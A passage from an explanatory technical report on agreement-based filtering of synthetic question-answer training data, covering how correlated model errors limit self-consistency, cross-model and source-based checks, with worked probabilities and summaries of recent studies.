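In their own pipeline, a text model reads the paragraphs in which a paper discusses a figure, and writes a question and the correct answer without seeing the figure. A vision-language model that sees the figure then adds three wrong options. In the first text check, a model given the paragraphs must pick the correct option. In the second, a model given only the caption must fail to pick it, since otherwise the question does not require the figure. Finally, a vision-language model must pick the correct option from only the figure and its caption. The text checks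 cut 261,116 pairs to 55,372, and the check against the figure left 20,272, about 8% of the original number.

Li and colleagues then trained the same model on 20,272 pairs from each stage, so that no version had an advantage in quantity. The results are changes in the average benchmark score, in points, relative to the model before this training:

| Training data, 20,272 pairs each | Change in average score |
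|---|---|
| Unfiltered | −0.37 |
| After the text checks | +0.24 |
| After the text checks and the check against the figure | +2.05 |

Unlike Cheng's ablation, this comparison uses training sets of equal size, so the difference must come from which examples were selected. The unfiltered pairs did not help, and almost all of the benefit came with the last check, which required an answer taken from the text to match one read from the figure. The benefit may not all be due to more accurate answers, since the last check also removes questions that a reader cannot answer without the rest of the paper.

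The gain of about two points is much smaller than the 14 to 27 points in Cheng's medical runs. The base models, tests and subjects all differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a developer who adds an agreement filter and changes nothing else should expect a gain closer to two points than to twenty.

Li's filter also has an advantage over Cheng's because its two answers come from different evidence. The text model can misread a paragraph and the vision model can misread a figure, but they are unlikely to choose the same wrong option. Li and colleagues warn that when the generator and the checker both look at the same image, they may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't reliably show that the image supports the answer. That warning applies to Cheng's two answers, which come from the same model, image and caption.

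## When agreement shows that an answer is right

Two matching answers are strong evidence that the answer is right if wrong answers rarely match each other, and weak evidence if they usually do.

### Two answers that fail independently

Suppose the generator answers a question about the harbor twice, once in a phrase and once at length. The short answer is right with probability a and the long one with probability b. Assume for now that the answers fail independently, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. Let c be the probability that two wrong answers match, for example if both give three tanks when there are two.

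A pair can pass the filter in two ways. Either both answers are right, which has probability ab, or both are wrong and match, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − b)c. (This assumes a question with one right answer and a judge that makes no mistakes.) Kept accuracy is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

kept accuracy = ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)c)

If a = 0.64 and b = 0.61, then ab is 0.39 and (1 − a)(1 − b) is 0.14. These values of a and b are close to the scores of Cheng's medical answers before filtering, treated here as if they were shares of correct answers.

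| Chance that two wrong answers match (c) | Yield | Kept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 85% |
| 1 | 53% | 74% |

The filter raises accuracy above the original 64% in every row, but the filtered data could be nearly clean or have a quarter of its answers wrong. A developer can't tell which row applies just from knowing how accurate each answer is.

Agreement filtering keeps the most data where the kept answers are least accurate, because matching mistakes also add examples to the dataset. A filter that keeps more data than expected may be letting shared mistakes through.

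The value of c depends partly on the question. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so c is 1 and kept accuracy can be no higher than in the bottom row. With four options and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong answers, c is 1/3 and kept accuracy is 89%. A question about a date or a name has many possible wrong answers, but c can still be high if the generator strongly prefers one of them.

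### Answers that fail together

Independence is a poor assumption for two answers from one model, since a blurred photograph is likely to spoil both. Let d be the amount by which the chance that both are right exceeds ab. If a and b stay fixed, the chance that both are wrong must exceed (1 − a)(1 − b) by the same amount, so the general formula is:

kept accuracy = (ab + d) ÷ (ab + d + ((1 − a)(1 − b) + d)c)

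With the same a and b, d can be at most 0.22, which means that the long answer is never right unless the short one is too. Kept accuracy then falls from 97% to 94% if c is 0.1, from 85% to 77% if c is 0.5, and from 74% to 63% if c is 1. In the last case the filter achieves nothing. But the loss is small when wrong answers seldom match, so **a developer should worry less about whether two answers fail on the same questions than about whether they fail in the same way.**

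Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, states the result in a form that covers any check, whether or not it compares two answers. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 64% means odds of 1.78. A check changes them as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of accepting a right answer ÷ chance of accepting a wrong one)

In the table's first row, the filter accepts 61% of the right short answers and 3.9% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 16. By Bayes' rule, acceptance raises the odds that an answer is right from 1.78 to about 28, a probability of 97%. This holds however the two answers came to agree, as long as both acceptance rates come from the generator's own answers. Rates from another generator may not apply, because its mistakes differ.

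A high acceptance rate alone also doesn't show that accepted answers are right, because the change in the odds depends on the ratio. A check that accepts 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones doesn't change the odds that an answer is right.

### A thousand questions

Real datasets mix questions on which the generator makes occasional errors with questions on which it makes the same mistake almost every time. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions about harbors. On 800 of them, its errors are scattered. On the other 200, a water tower stands beside the fuel tanks, and the generator nearly always counts the tower as a fuel tank. Suppose also that, within each group, errors in the short answers are independent of errors in the long answers.

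| | Scattered errors | Shared misconception | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance that each answer is right | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| Chance that two wrong answers match | 10% | 90% | – |
| Kept pairs, right | 392 | 2 | 394 |
| Kept pairs, wrong | 7 | 146 | 153 |
| Kept pairs, total | 399 | 148 | 547 |

The first group has 800 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 392 right pairs and 800 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 7, wrong ones. The same calculation applies to the second group.

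The filter raises accuracy from 58% to 72%. It removes 233 of the 240 scattered mistakes, but also about a third of the right answers. The filter works well if judged by the average quality of the data.

The agreement filter removes only 34 of the 180 wrong answers that call a water tower a fuel tank. Their share of all mistakes rises from 43% to 95%, and their number in every 1,000 pairs rises from 180 to 267. A developer who generates more data to replace the discarded pairs would therefore show the trained model this mistake about 1.5 times as often as without the filter. These answers all teach the model the same mistake, whereas scattered mistakes push its answers in different directions.

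The kept answers are 72% accurate. A developer who knew only the overall accuracy of 58%, and assumed that the two answers were independent and that two wrong answers matched 10% of the time, would predict 95%. The actual figure is lower because most of the cases in which both answers are wrong come from the misconception questions. Over the whole dataset, two wrong answers match 65% of the time.

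### The optimistic theory and its assumptions

The first mathematical result linking agreement to truth is Condorcet's, from 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to be right. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that this probability rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of three voters is right 78% of the time, and that of eleven is right 92% of the time.

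Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, apply this reasoning to a consistency filter. Suppose each of k samples gives the favored answer with probability θ, where θ is above one half. The chance that the vote misses that answer is at most

exp(−2k(θ − ½)²)

With 40 samples and θ = 0.7, the chance that the majority vote misses the favored answer is at most about 4%. The paper concludes that consistency filtering is exponentially reliable under mild conditions. But θ in the proof is the probability of the answer the model favors, which may not be the true one. That is enough for the paper's purpose of finding the typical opinion of a given role, such as a doctor or a patient, on a subjective question. For questions of fact, the proof shows only that the vote is likely to find the answer the model favors.

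Even then, a narrow preference takes many samples to establish. If θ is 0.55, guaranteeing an error of at most 5% takes about 600 samples.

Aksu shows that when each sample is right less than half the time, more votes instead make a right majority exponentially less likely. On the water-tower questions, where each answer is right 10% of the time, the chance that most of 40 samples are right is below three in a million, so voting almost always produces the wrong answer.

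The right answer must be more likely than not when a question has two options, but Aksu shows that with many options it only has to be more common than each wrong one. Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, and two wrong answers match 10% of the time. If the filter keeps an answer when two independent attempts agree, 65% of the kept answers are right. Filtering can therefore help a generator that is usually wrong, as long as its mistakes are spread over many different answers.

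Research on co-training gives another reason to trust agreement. Blum and Mitchell introduced this method in 1998. It trains two classifiers on different views of each example, such as a name and the words around it, and uses each to label data for the other. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that the rate at which the two classifiers agree on unlabeled examples can set an upper bound on how often each is wrong.

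The proof assumes that the two views are independent given the true label. The label is then the only thing the views have in common, so if two classifiers agree often, their predictions must depend on it. Unlabeled data still cannot establish which label is which. Two classifiers that both call every city a person and every person a city would agree perfectly, and a few labeled examples are needed to detect the error. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that the independence assumption is at best approximately true in practice. It is clearly false for Cheng's short and long answers, which share a model, an image and a caption.

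*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of Condorcet's theorem: each voter picks exactly one of two options, and the voters are independent, equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong. According to the paper, correlated errors can erode or even reverse the advantage of a majority. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence is in fundamental tension with their competence, so a developer cannot always fix this by making the answers more independent. For example, hiding the caption from the generator for one of its two answers would make the answers more independent but would probably make that answer worse.

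### What happens when votes are not independent

Requiring more answers to agree can lower accuracy, as it does with the thousand questions. Suppose the filter requires a third matching answer, and a third wrong answer matches the first two at the same rates as before, 10% in the large group and 90% for water towers. Each right pair in the large group survives with probability 0.7. Each wrong pair about water towers survives with probability 0.81, because the third answer is wrong 90% of the time and a wrong answer matches 90% of the time. The filter now keeps about 393 questions, and their accuracy is 70%, down from 72%. Requiring a fourth matching answer lowers accuracy to 67%.

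*Bridging Dependence* and the jury theorems treat voters as people, but the same problem arises with language models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies votes by 28 language models on four tasks and notes that the models often make errors on the same cases, whereas the guarantees for voting and self-consistency assume that they do not.

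In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies (Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) made calls on the same stocks on the same dates. Their majority would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent. It was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one such model alone. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, and by the paper's estimate the three votes were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Stock prices are an extreme case, because little can be known about them in advance and the models have probably read the same news.

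Agreement can still be useful when errors are only partly independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classifies speakers at city council meetings by running one model with three prompts. Between 24% and 30% of each prompt's errors were ones that neither of the others made. A majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single prompt. Requiring two of the classifiers to agree gave the highest precision at identifying members of the public, 93%. So a single model can check itself to some extent if the prompts differ enough to produce different errors.

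Assuming that answers are independent is most misleading when agreement looks most convincing. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates a panel of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong together on about one question in twenty million. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens on about one in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 66. A person who sees 14 identical verdicts cannot tell from them whether all 14 are wrong. The panels are simulated, but the arithmetic applies to any filter that relies on unanimity.

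Some of this correlation arises only because certain questions are hard for every model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) separates this effect from other dependence by simulating how a panel of language-model judges would vote if they were independent given the right answer and the question's difficulty. The gap between the simulated and real accuracy measures the dependence that difficulty doesn't explain. The thousand questions would need similar treatment, since a developer who sorted them into the two groups would find no dependence left within either.

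### Short and long answers to the same question

The most direct evidence on answer form comes from the SLAQ benchmark. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš prepared five factual questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure. Sixteen open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered every question on its own. In a separate run, they answered one long question per topic that asked for all five facts, so the long answer could not copy the short ones. Another model graded both kinds of answer against Wikipedia, and its grades matched a human's on 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones.

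For nearly every model, the two answers were either both right or both wrong on 73% to 78% of the facts. Larger models did no better on this measure than small ones.

These figures rule out the possibility that most of the models' answers to the two forms were independent. Most models were right on 30% to 50% of the facts in either form. Two independent answers with accuracies in that range would be both right or both wrong at most 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Much of the agreement above that level may come from the mixture of popular and obscure topics, since a model trained on little text about a subject will fail on it in both forms.

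When both answers received the same grade, they were more often both wrong than both right. The paper found this for all sixteen models, with the share of facts on which both answers were wrong exceeding the share on which both were right by 0.01 to 0.51.

SLAQ compares the grades of two answers, not the answers themselves, so its 73% to 78% is not the yield of a filter. If a model dates the First Punic War to "264 to 243 BCE" in one answer and "264 to 241 AD" in the other, SLAQ counts the two as aligned because both are wrong, but a filter would discard them. SLAQ defines alignment this way to separate facts that a model does not know from facts that it knows but fails to retrieve in one of the forms, and this definition leaves c unmeasured.

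Suppose a model's two answers are both right on 25% of the facts and both wrong on 50%, and that 41% of its short answers are right. The two answers then share a grade on 75% of the facts, and the share where both are right is 25 percentage points lower than the share where both are wrong.

| Share of the both-wrong cases in which the answers match | Yield | Kept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% |
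| 10% | 30% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 75% | 33% |

Every row is compatible with the same SLAQ scores, which don't show whether the wrong answers matched. If more than about 72% of the shared failures were identical, the filter would make the data less accurate. Anyone with the models' outputs could still check for matches and find out which row applies.

SLAQ also found that models got 51% of the facts right when a long question asked for them first and 30% when it asked for them fifth, and that one mistake made the next more likely. This is a reason to write long answers that deal with one question at a time, as Cheng's do, though the later claims in such an answer may well be less accurate than the one the filter tests.

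The same level of agreement can also mean quite different levels of accuracy, depending on how the model arrives at its answers. In *When is the consistent prediction likely to be a correct prediction?*, Nguyen, Mekala and colleagues (2024) sampled answers to math problems from two open models, sorted them by length and took the most common answer within each length band. That answer was about equally common in every band, but it was much more often right when it came from longer texts, which were more likely to contain step-by-step reasoning. Answers given in the first few words were less likely to be right than answers reached through reasoning. A threshold tuned on worked solutions may therefore fail on one-phrase answers.

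### Direct and decomposed answers

A model can also reach two short answers to the same question by different methods. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,433 questions that take several steps, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models had no documents to consult. Each gave a direct answer in one go, and a decomposed answer using a list of simpler questions, which in this example would ask for the founding members, their capitals and the most northerly of those. The researchers checked every list by hand, so a disagreement between the two answers points to a fault in the model's knowledge or execution and not to a bad plan.

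To measure the link between agreement and correctness, the researchers divided the number of correct direct answers that matched the decomposed answer by the number of correct ones that did not. They call this ratio the reliability multiplier. It was 12.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the CRAG benchmark.

A multiplier of 12.4 means that 12.4 of every 13.4 correct answers were in the agreeing group. GPT-5.1's direct answers were right on 65.0% of the questions, so they were both right and in agreement on about 60% (65.0 × 12.4 ÷ 13.4). The two answers agreed on 81.6% of the questions, so the kept accuracy is 60 ÷ 81.6, or about 74%. The last column below uses the same kind of calculation. Its values are approximate because the paper rounds its figures and its tables do not match each other exactly.

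| Model and benchmark | Direct answers right | Answers that agreed | Right among those that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Bamboogle | 45.5% | 48.0% | about 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, CRAG | 41.7% | 51.9% | about 60% |
| GPT-5.1, Bamboogle | 84.6% | 88.6% | just over 90% |
| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 65.0% | 81.6% | about 74% |

Answers that agree are more often correct in every row, but the gain ranges from about 6 to about 40 points. The weaker model gained the most on Bamboogle, where only about a tenth of its wrong answers survived the comparison. On CRAG, about 60% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers survived. Madhwal and colleagues note, as one limitation of the method, that on such datasets even the strongest models can give the same wrong answer however the question is asked.

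Models that agree with themselves more often tend to get a higher multiplier, whether or not agreement indicates correctness. If agreement had nothing to do with correctness, GPT-5.1's multiplier on CRAG would be 81.6 ÷ 18.4, or 4.4, and Llama's on Bamboogle would be 0.9. The actual multipliers were 12.4 and 10.2, so agreement was a much stronger signal of correctness for Llama, despite its lower multiplier.

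The paper also reports correlations of up to 0.98 between accuracy and consistency. These correlations are based on whole models' results on whole benchmarks, so they show that models that agree with themselves more often tend to be right more often. This is useful for choosing a generator, but it does not show that a particular answer is right when a model gives it repeatedly.

When the direct and decomposed answers of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed, both were wrong about 67% of the time. In the other cases only one was right, and it was the direct answer about half the time. A filter for training data therefore does better to drop such questions than to guess which answer to keep.

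### An answer and the model's verdict on it

Earlier work compares a model's answer with the same model's judgment of that answer. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) starts with an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. Across several tasks, GPT-4 judged its own answers correct only 76% of the time.

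A model that always approves would score 100% on a simple version of this test. The researchers therefore prompted the generator for a wrong answer as well as a right one, or shuffled the order of the options, so that a consistent model sometimes had to answer "False" or pick option B. The same precaution is sensible in any filter that asks a model to confirm an answer, because approval from a model that approves everything doesn't change the odds that the answer is right.

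On factual questions, the answers that passed scored 10% higher than those that failed. The researchers then trained Alpaca-30B, an open model of the time, only on cases where answer and verdict agreed, and repeated the process. They compare the method to co-training, with the answer and the verdict as the two views. The method worked best where the model's answering and judging had complementary strengths, as in arithmetic, where both improved. Where one was much stronger, only the weaker one improved. With a smaller model, Alpaca-7B, training on the agreeing cases sometimes did no better than training on all of them. The researchers suspect that this model was too inaccurate for agreement to be a good sign that an answer was right.

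They warn that a model can be consistent when both its answer and its verdict are wrong, and their results on factual questions support this. Over three rounds of training, consistency rose from 80% to 96%, while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. By the end, the model rejected fewer than 4% of its own answers. Even if all of those were wrong, filtering them out would have raised accuracy only to about 70%.

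## Other answers that can be compared

A filter can compare a short answer with a long one, but the second answer can also come from another run of the same model, from the run that wrote the question, from a different model, or from a text or image outside the model. These options require different amounts of resources, but more importantly, they differ in which mistakes the two answers are likely to share.

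### Several answers from one model

The simplest option is self-consistency, a vote among several answers from one model. *DS2-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) uses it to build training data for a specialist field from only a description of the task. The generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, lists keywords for the field and writes questions about them that range from recalling a fact to designing something new. It then answers each question five times, with some randomness in its word choice.

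For N responses, the vote share of a response y is

V(y) = (number of the N responses with the same final answer as y) ÷ N

The filter drops a question if fewer than three of its five responses give the same answer. Otherwise, it adds a response that gave the majority answer to the training set. The developer would have needed one response anyway, so the check adds four model calls per question.

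A program can count votes only if it can find the final answer in each response, so the prompts fix the format. A multiple-choice response must end with a line giving the letter, a response about a biomedical abstract must end with "yes," "no" or "maybe," and a math response must put its result in a marked place.

Xu and colleagues trained three small models on 6,000 pairs for each of seven benchmarks in finance, medicine, science, logic and math. Mistral-7B's average score rose from 9.7% to 37.8%, but much of that gain probably came from learning to answer in the required form. Before training, it scored 14.9% on the yes, no or maybe questions, where guessing would get about 33%. Qwen2.5-7B, which could already answer in the required form, rose from 48.9% to 55.0%, compared with 53.1% using the best rival method of generating data.

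Those comparisons also include the effects of the keywords and question types. To test the filter alone, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on filtered and unfiltered versions of four datasets. Filtering improved results on all four, though they show the gains only in a chart. One of the researchers checked 500 sampled pairs and judged the responses valid in 91% of the grade-school math pairs and 95% of the medical ones. Without the same check on unfiltered pairs, we can't tell how much the vote improved accuracy.

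### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of three matching answers out of five can reject some questions but never a yes-or-no question, because any five yes-or-no answers include at least three that match. The table gives the chance that a model picking options at random would meet the threshold.

| Options | 3 of 5 must match | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 38% | 6% |
| 3 | 63% | 14% | 1% |
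| 4 | 41% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

A model that leans toward one option, as most do, passes more often still. **The threshold should therefore depend on the answer format, and a dataset that mixes formats needs more than one.**

A stricter threshold also loses right answers. If each attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the right answer gets at least three of five votes 84% of the time, at least four 53% of the time and all five only 17% of the time. Taking more samples also filters out guesses, but loses fewer right answers than raising the threshold. On a yes-or-no question, a guessing model passes a 60% threshold every time with five samples but only about 27% of the time with 40, though this takes eight times as many model calls.

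A developer can also rank the examples by a score and keep the top slice. Stoisser, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering*, did this for predictions of whether a gene's activity rises, falls or stays the same after a drug or a genetic change. Testing such predictions in a laboratory is expensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 48,000 predictions with explanations, and the researchers scored each one by combining its agreement with other samples and its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the model was to produce that wording.

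The score predicted accuracy, but only weakly. Accuracy was 42% over the whole set, 45% in the best-scoring tenth and 49% in the best-scoring hundredth, which had only 480 examples. Even so, Qwen3-32B reached 57% accuracy after training on the best tenth, compared with 48% after training on a random tenth and 52% after training on everything. It reached 62% after training on data built with the laboratory answers.

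Stoisser and colleagues kept the best tenth of examples for each of the three possible answers, because keeping the best tenth overall did much worse. Models are more confident about some answers than others, so a single cut-off mostly selects examples by which answer the model gave. If a few answers are common in the data, a developer should check how many examples of each survive filtering.

### The answer written with the question

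A model that writes a question can also answer it in the same run, and a filter can then compare this stored answer with the majority answer from later attempts. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) calls this an answer-consistency filter. In that paper, Qwen3-4B reads two example questions, reasons its way to a new one and solves it. The filter later gives the model only the new question, samples several responses and drops the question if the majority answer differs from the stored one.

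A model that writes a question can have information that a solver lacks. For example, it can multiply 17 by 23 to get 391, then write a question that requires the two prime factors of 391, which a solver has to search for. The writer can also make mistakes that a solver wouldn't, such as changing a number in the question after working out the answer. The writer's answer and the solver's answer are therefore likely to go wrong in different ways, at least when the mistake is in the calculation. If the model has learned something false, it will probably write the question around the error and repeat it when solving.

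The filter also checks whether the stored answer matches later attempts, which a plain vote among those attempts does not. If the stored answer is 12 and seven of eight later attempts give 14, the attempts agree with each other well enough to pass a self-consistency filter. The question then stays in the data, and so does the 12 unless the developer replaces it.

Yu and colleagues generated 5,000 questions and trained a 4-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question many times, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the stored answer. If the stored answer is wrong, training reinforces wrong attempts. The scores below are averages over three math tests and one science test. The model scored 36.1% before training.

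| Filter | Questions kept | Average score | Score with only 893 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Self-consistency (at least half the votes agree) | 4,034 | 55.1% | about 53% |
| Answer-consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% | 54.2% |

The right-hand column comes from a second set of runs, in which Yu and colleagues cut every dataset to 893 questions, the size of a human-written set they also tested. The filters still helped, by about two and three points, so the gain comes from better questions, not dataset size. Training on the 893 filtered questions also produced a better model than training on all 5,000 unfiltered ones. Quantity still mattered, as the score rose to 58.7% with 10,000 questions that had passed the answer-consistency filter.

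More than half of the 4.2-point gain in the main runs comes from AMC 23, where the score rose by ten points. The science test score rose by only one point. The filters rank in the same order at both sizes, which makes the ranking more believable, but the gaps between them are small.

The method depends on a good stored answer, as a variant of the experiment shows. When the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning, only 646 of 5,000 questions (13%) passed the answer-consistency filter. A model trained on these questions scored 45.1%, compared with 53.0% for one trained on unfiltered questions with reasoned answers. Questions that a small model can answer without reasoning are probably easy, and a model learns little from a small set of easy questions. The self-consistency filter kept 3,369 of the same 5,000 questions but raised the score only from 42.7% to 43.2%, presumably because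 the answers written without reasoning stayed in the data.

Xu and colleagues use the winner of the vote as the answer in the training set. When Yu and colleagues tried this, the filtered data trained slightly worse models than data with a single sampled answer did (52.2% against 53.6% with one way of writing questions, and 54.5% against 55.5% with another). The vote seems to have been more useful for rejecting questions than for correcting answers. The self-consistency filter was also less useful when the weaker base model supplied the answers, changing the average score by between −0.7 and +2.1 points.

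### Answers from different models

A second model has its own training data and may not share the generator's mistakes. *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026) uses other models together with a stored answer. A model reads a paper from the journal *Nature Communications* and writes multiple-choice questions with answers. It then rephrases each question and adds options, for example going from four to ten, which makes it harder to match the stored answer by chance. Two models, one from Alibaba and one from Mistral, answer each question four times without seeing the paper. They can also choose an extra option for questions that have no answer, and the pipeline drops a question if most of the votes go to that option.

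The researchers grouped the rest by how the eight votes were split, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, examine 500 questions from each group. For the two groups where the votes supported the stored answer, they also compared Gemini's answers with the stored ones.

| How the eight votes fell | Gemini's answer matches the stored one | Gemini rates the question clear | Gemini rates the question difficult |
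|---|---|---|---|
| All match the stored answer | 96% | 97% | 41% |
| Most match the stored answer | 80% | 89% | 59% |
| Most choose a different answer | – | 87% | 60% |
| No answer gets more than half | – | 71% | 71% |

Gemini can make the same mistakes as the voters, so the 96% figure may make the unanimous group look better than it is. The clarity column shows that questions on which most votes went against the stored answer were nearly as clear as those on which most votes supported it, so unclear wording explains little of the difference between these two groups. When most votes go against the stored answer, that answer may be wrong, or the voters may have chosen the same tempting wrong option. The votes don't show which happened, so a filter that drops the whole group removes some good hard questions along with the bad labels.

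How much a second model adds depends on how often the two are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is the excess, written as d in the earlier formula for kept accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula to pairs of models that judge whether fixed claims are true. Because the verdicts are yes or no, the formula gives the share of false claims that both models accept.

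One study tested 15 open models on five datasets and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. It read each model's verdict from its internal activity using a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but barely changed the share of false claims that got past both models. That share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models were related.

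The formula explains why. Suppose two related models are each wrong on 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. Both accept 9.8% of the false claims. Replacing one of them with an unrelated model that is equally accurate lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the rate to 8.2%. But if the unrelated model is wrong on 25% of false claims, the rate is 9.5%, and nearly all of the benefit has gone. **A developer should look for an accurate second model first and an unrelated one second.**

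When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written verdicts instead of the probes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. This is a harsh test for a filter, because two mistaken models have more room to differ on a question with many possible answers than when they can only accept or reject a claim.

Even then, wrong answers often match. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, which the paper treats as a sign that the models collectively know the answer. If the questions have four options, this is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses would include the right answer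 98.7% of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the same thing over many more models. On a benchmark with four options, two models that are both wrong would match a third of the time if they chose at random, but the models matched well above that rate. Two Meta models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often, and so did more accurate models. The last finding is a problem for filtering, because the formula favors an accurate second model, which is also more likely to repeat the generator's mistakes.

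Different models' errors are also strongly correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

A developer can measure how much two models' errors overlap on a few hundred questions with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses two measures. Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, and error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If at least one model is wrong on 100 questions, both are wrong on 40 of these, and the wrong answers match on 20, then joint failure is 40% and error agreement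 is 50%. Multiplying the two gives 20%, the share of these 100 questions that would pass an agreement filter with a wrong answer. The paper also corrects for chance using how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match, which matters when a question has one especially tempting wrong option.

### Agreement with a source

All of these answers come from models. A filter can instead compare an answer with a passage, a definition or an image, as the VeriSciQA pipeline does when it checks answers against the figure. This is useful because the source doesn't share the model's errors. The comparison is easy when the answer is nearly a copy of the source, as in the data of Patel and colleagues. There, a judge with only 3.8 billion parameters also removed answers that the source document didn't support.

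*SAGE* describes a harder case. The pipeline is for clinics that can't send data to an outside company, so it uses a small local model, Qwen3-4B, to write medical exam questions from MeSH, the US National Library of Medicine's structured vocabulary of medical terms. The main risk is that the model gets a medical fact wrong. In an example from data made with Yu's method, a question describes sharp pain in the hand, and the explanation attributes it to C fibers, which carry slow, dull pain. The A-delta fibers that carry sharp pain are not among the options.

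*SAGE* includes the definition in the prompt for writing the question, then keeps the question if its answer matches the majority of three later attempts. The alternative is to let the model write freely and afterwards ask it whether the output contradicts the definition.

Models trained on data checked afterwards averaged 64.5% on five medical benchmarks, against 68.1% for the full pipeline. More than half of the gap comes from PubMedQA, where they scored 70.8% and the full pipeline scored 80.8%. On the other four benchmarks, the full pipeline led by between 0.3 and 3.1 points. The paper attributes the gap to small models' inability to detect subtle contradictions. This is plausible, since noticing that "C fibers" conflicts with a definition takes some of the knowledge that the model lacked when it wrote the question.

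Another ablation in the paper supports this reading. Leaving out the questions written from definitions and keeping those that connect several concepts gave an average of 66.2%, so checking against definitions afterwards did worse than not using them at all, perhaps because the check removed good questions or failed to remove bad ones. But the runs may differ in more than the placement of the definitions. The judge also had 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better with the same definitions.

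A source also covers only some questions. A definition of chronic pain isn't enough to decide which drug a particular patient should take, and many fields have no equivalent of MeSH. Where a good source exists, it makes sense to put it in the prompt and use any remaining budget for a check by a stronger model.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

Each of these filters needs a rule for when two answers count as the same, and that rule can do as much damage as a bad generator.

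Exact match is predictable and takes little compute. It works for letters and whole numbers but fails on equivalent answers written differently, such as "1,200 liters" and "1.2 cubic meters." It can also count different answers as equal, if a program extracts "1.2" from one response in liters and another in cubic meters. Fixing the answer format or allowing a small tolerance for numbers avoids much of this. But with a tolerance, the size of the majority can depend on which answer the program starts from. If answers within 5% of each other count as equal, 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 doesn't match 108.

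Similarity scores compare the meaning of two texts by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They tolerate rewording but can miss a single word that changes the meaning. Lee, Rumsey and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALCON* that "return the average" and "return the highest" may score as similar although they are different requests.

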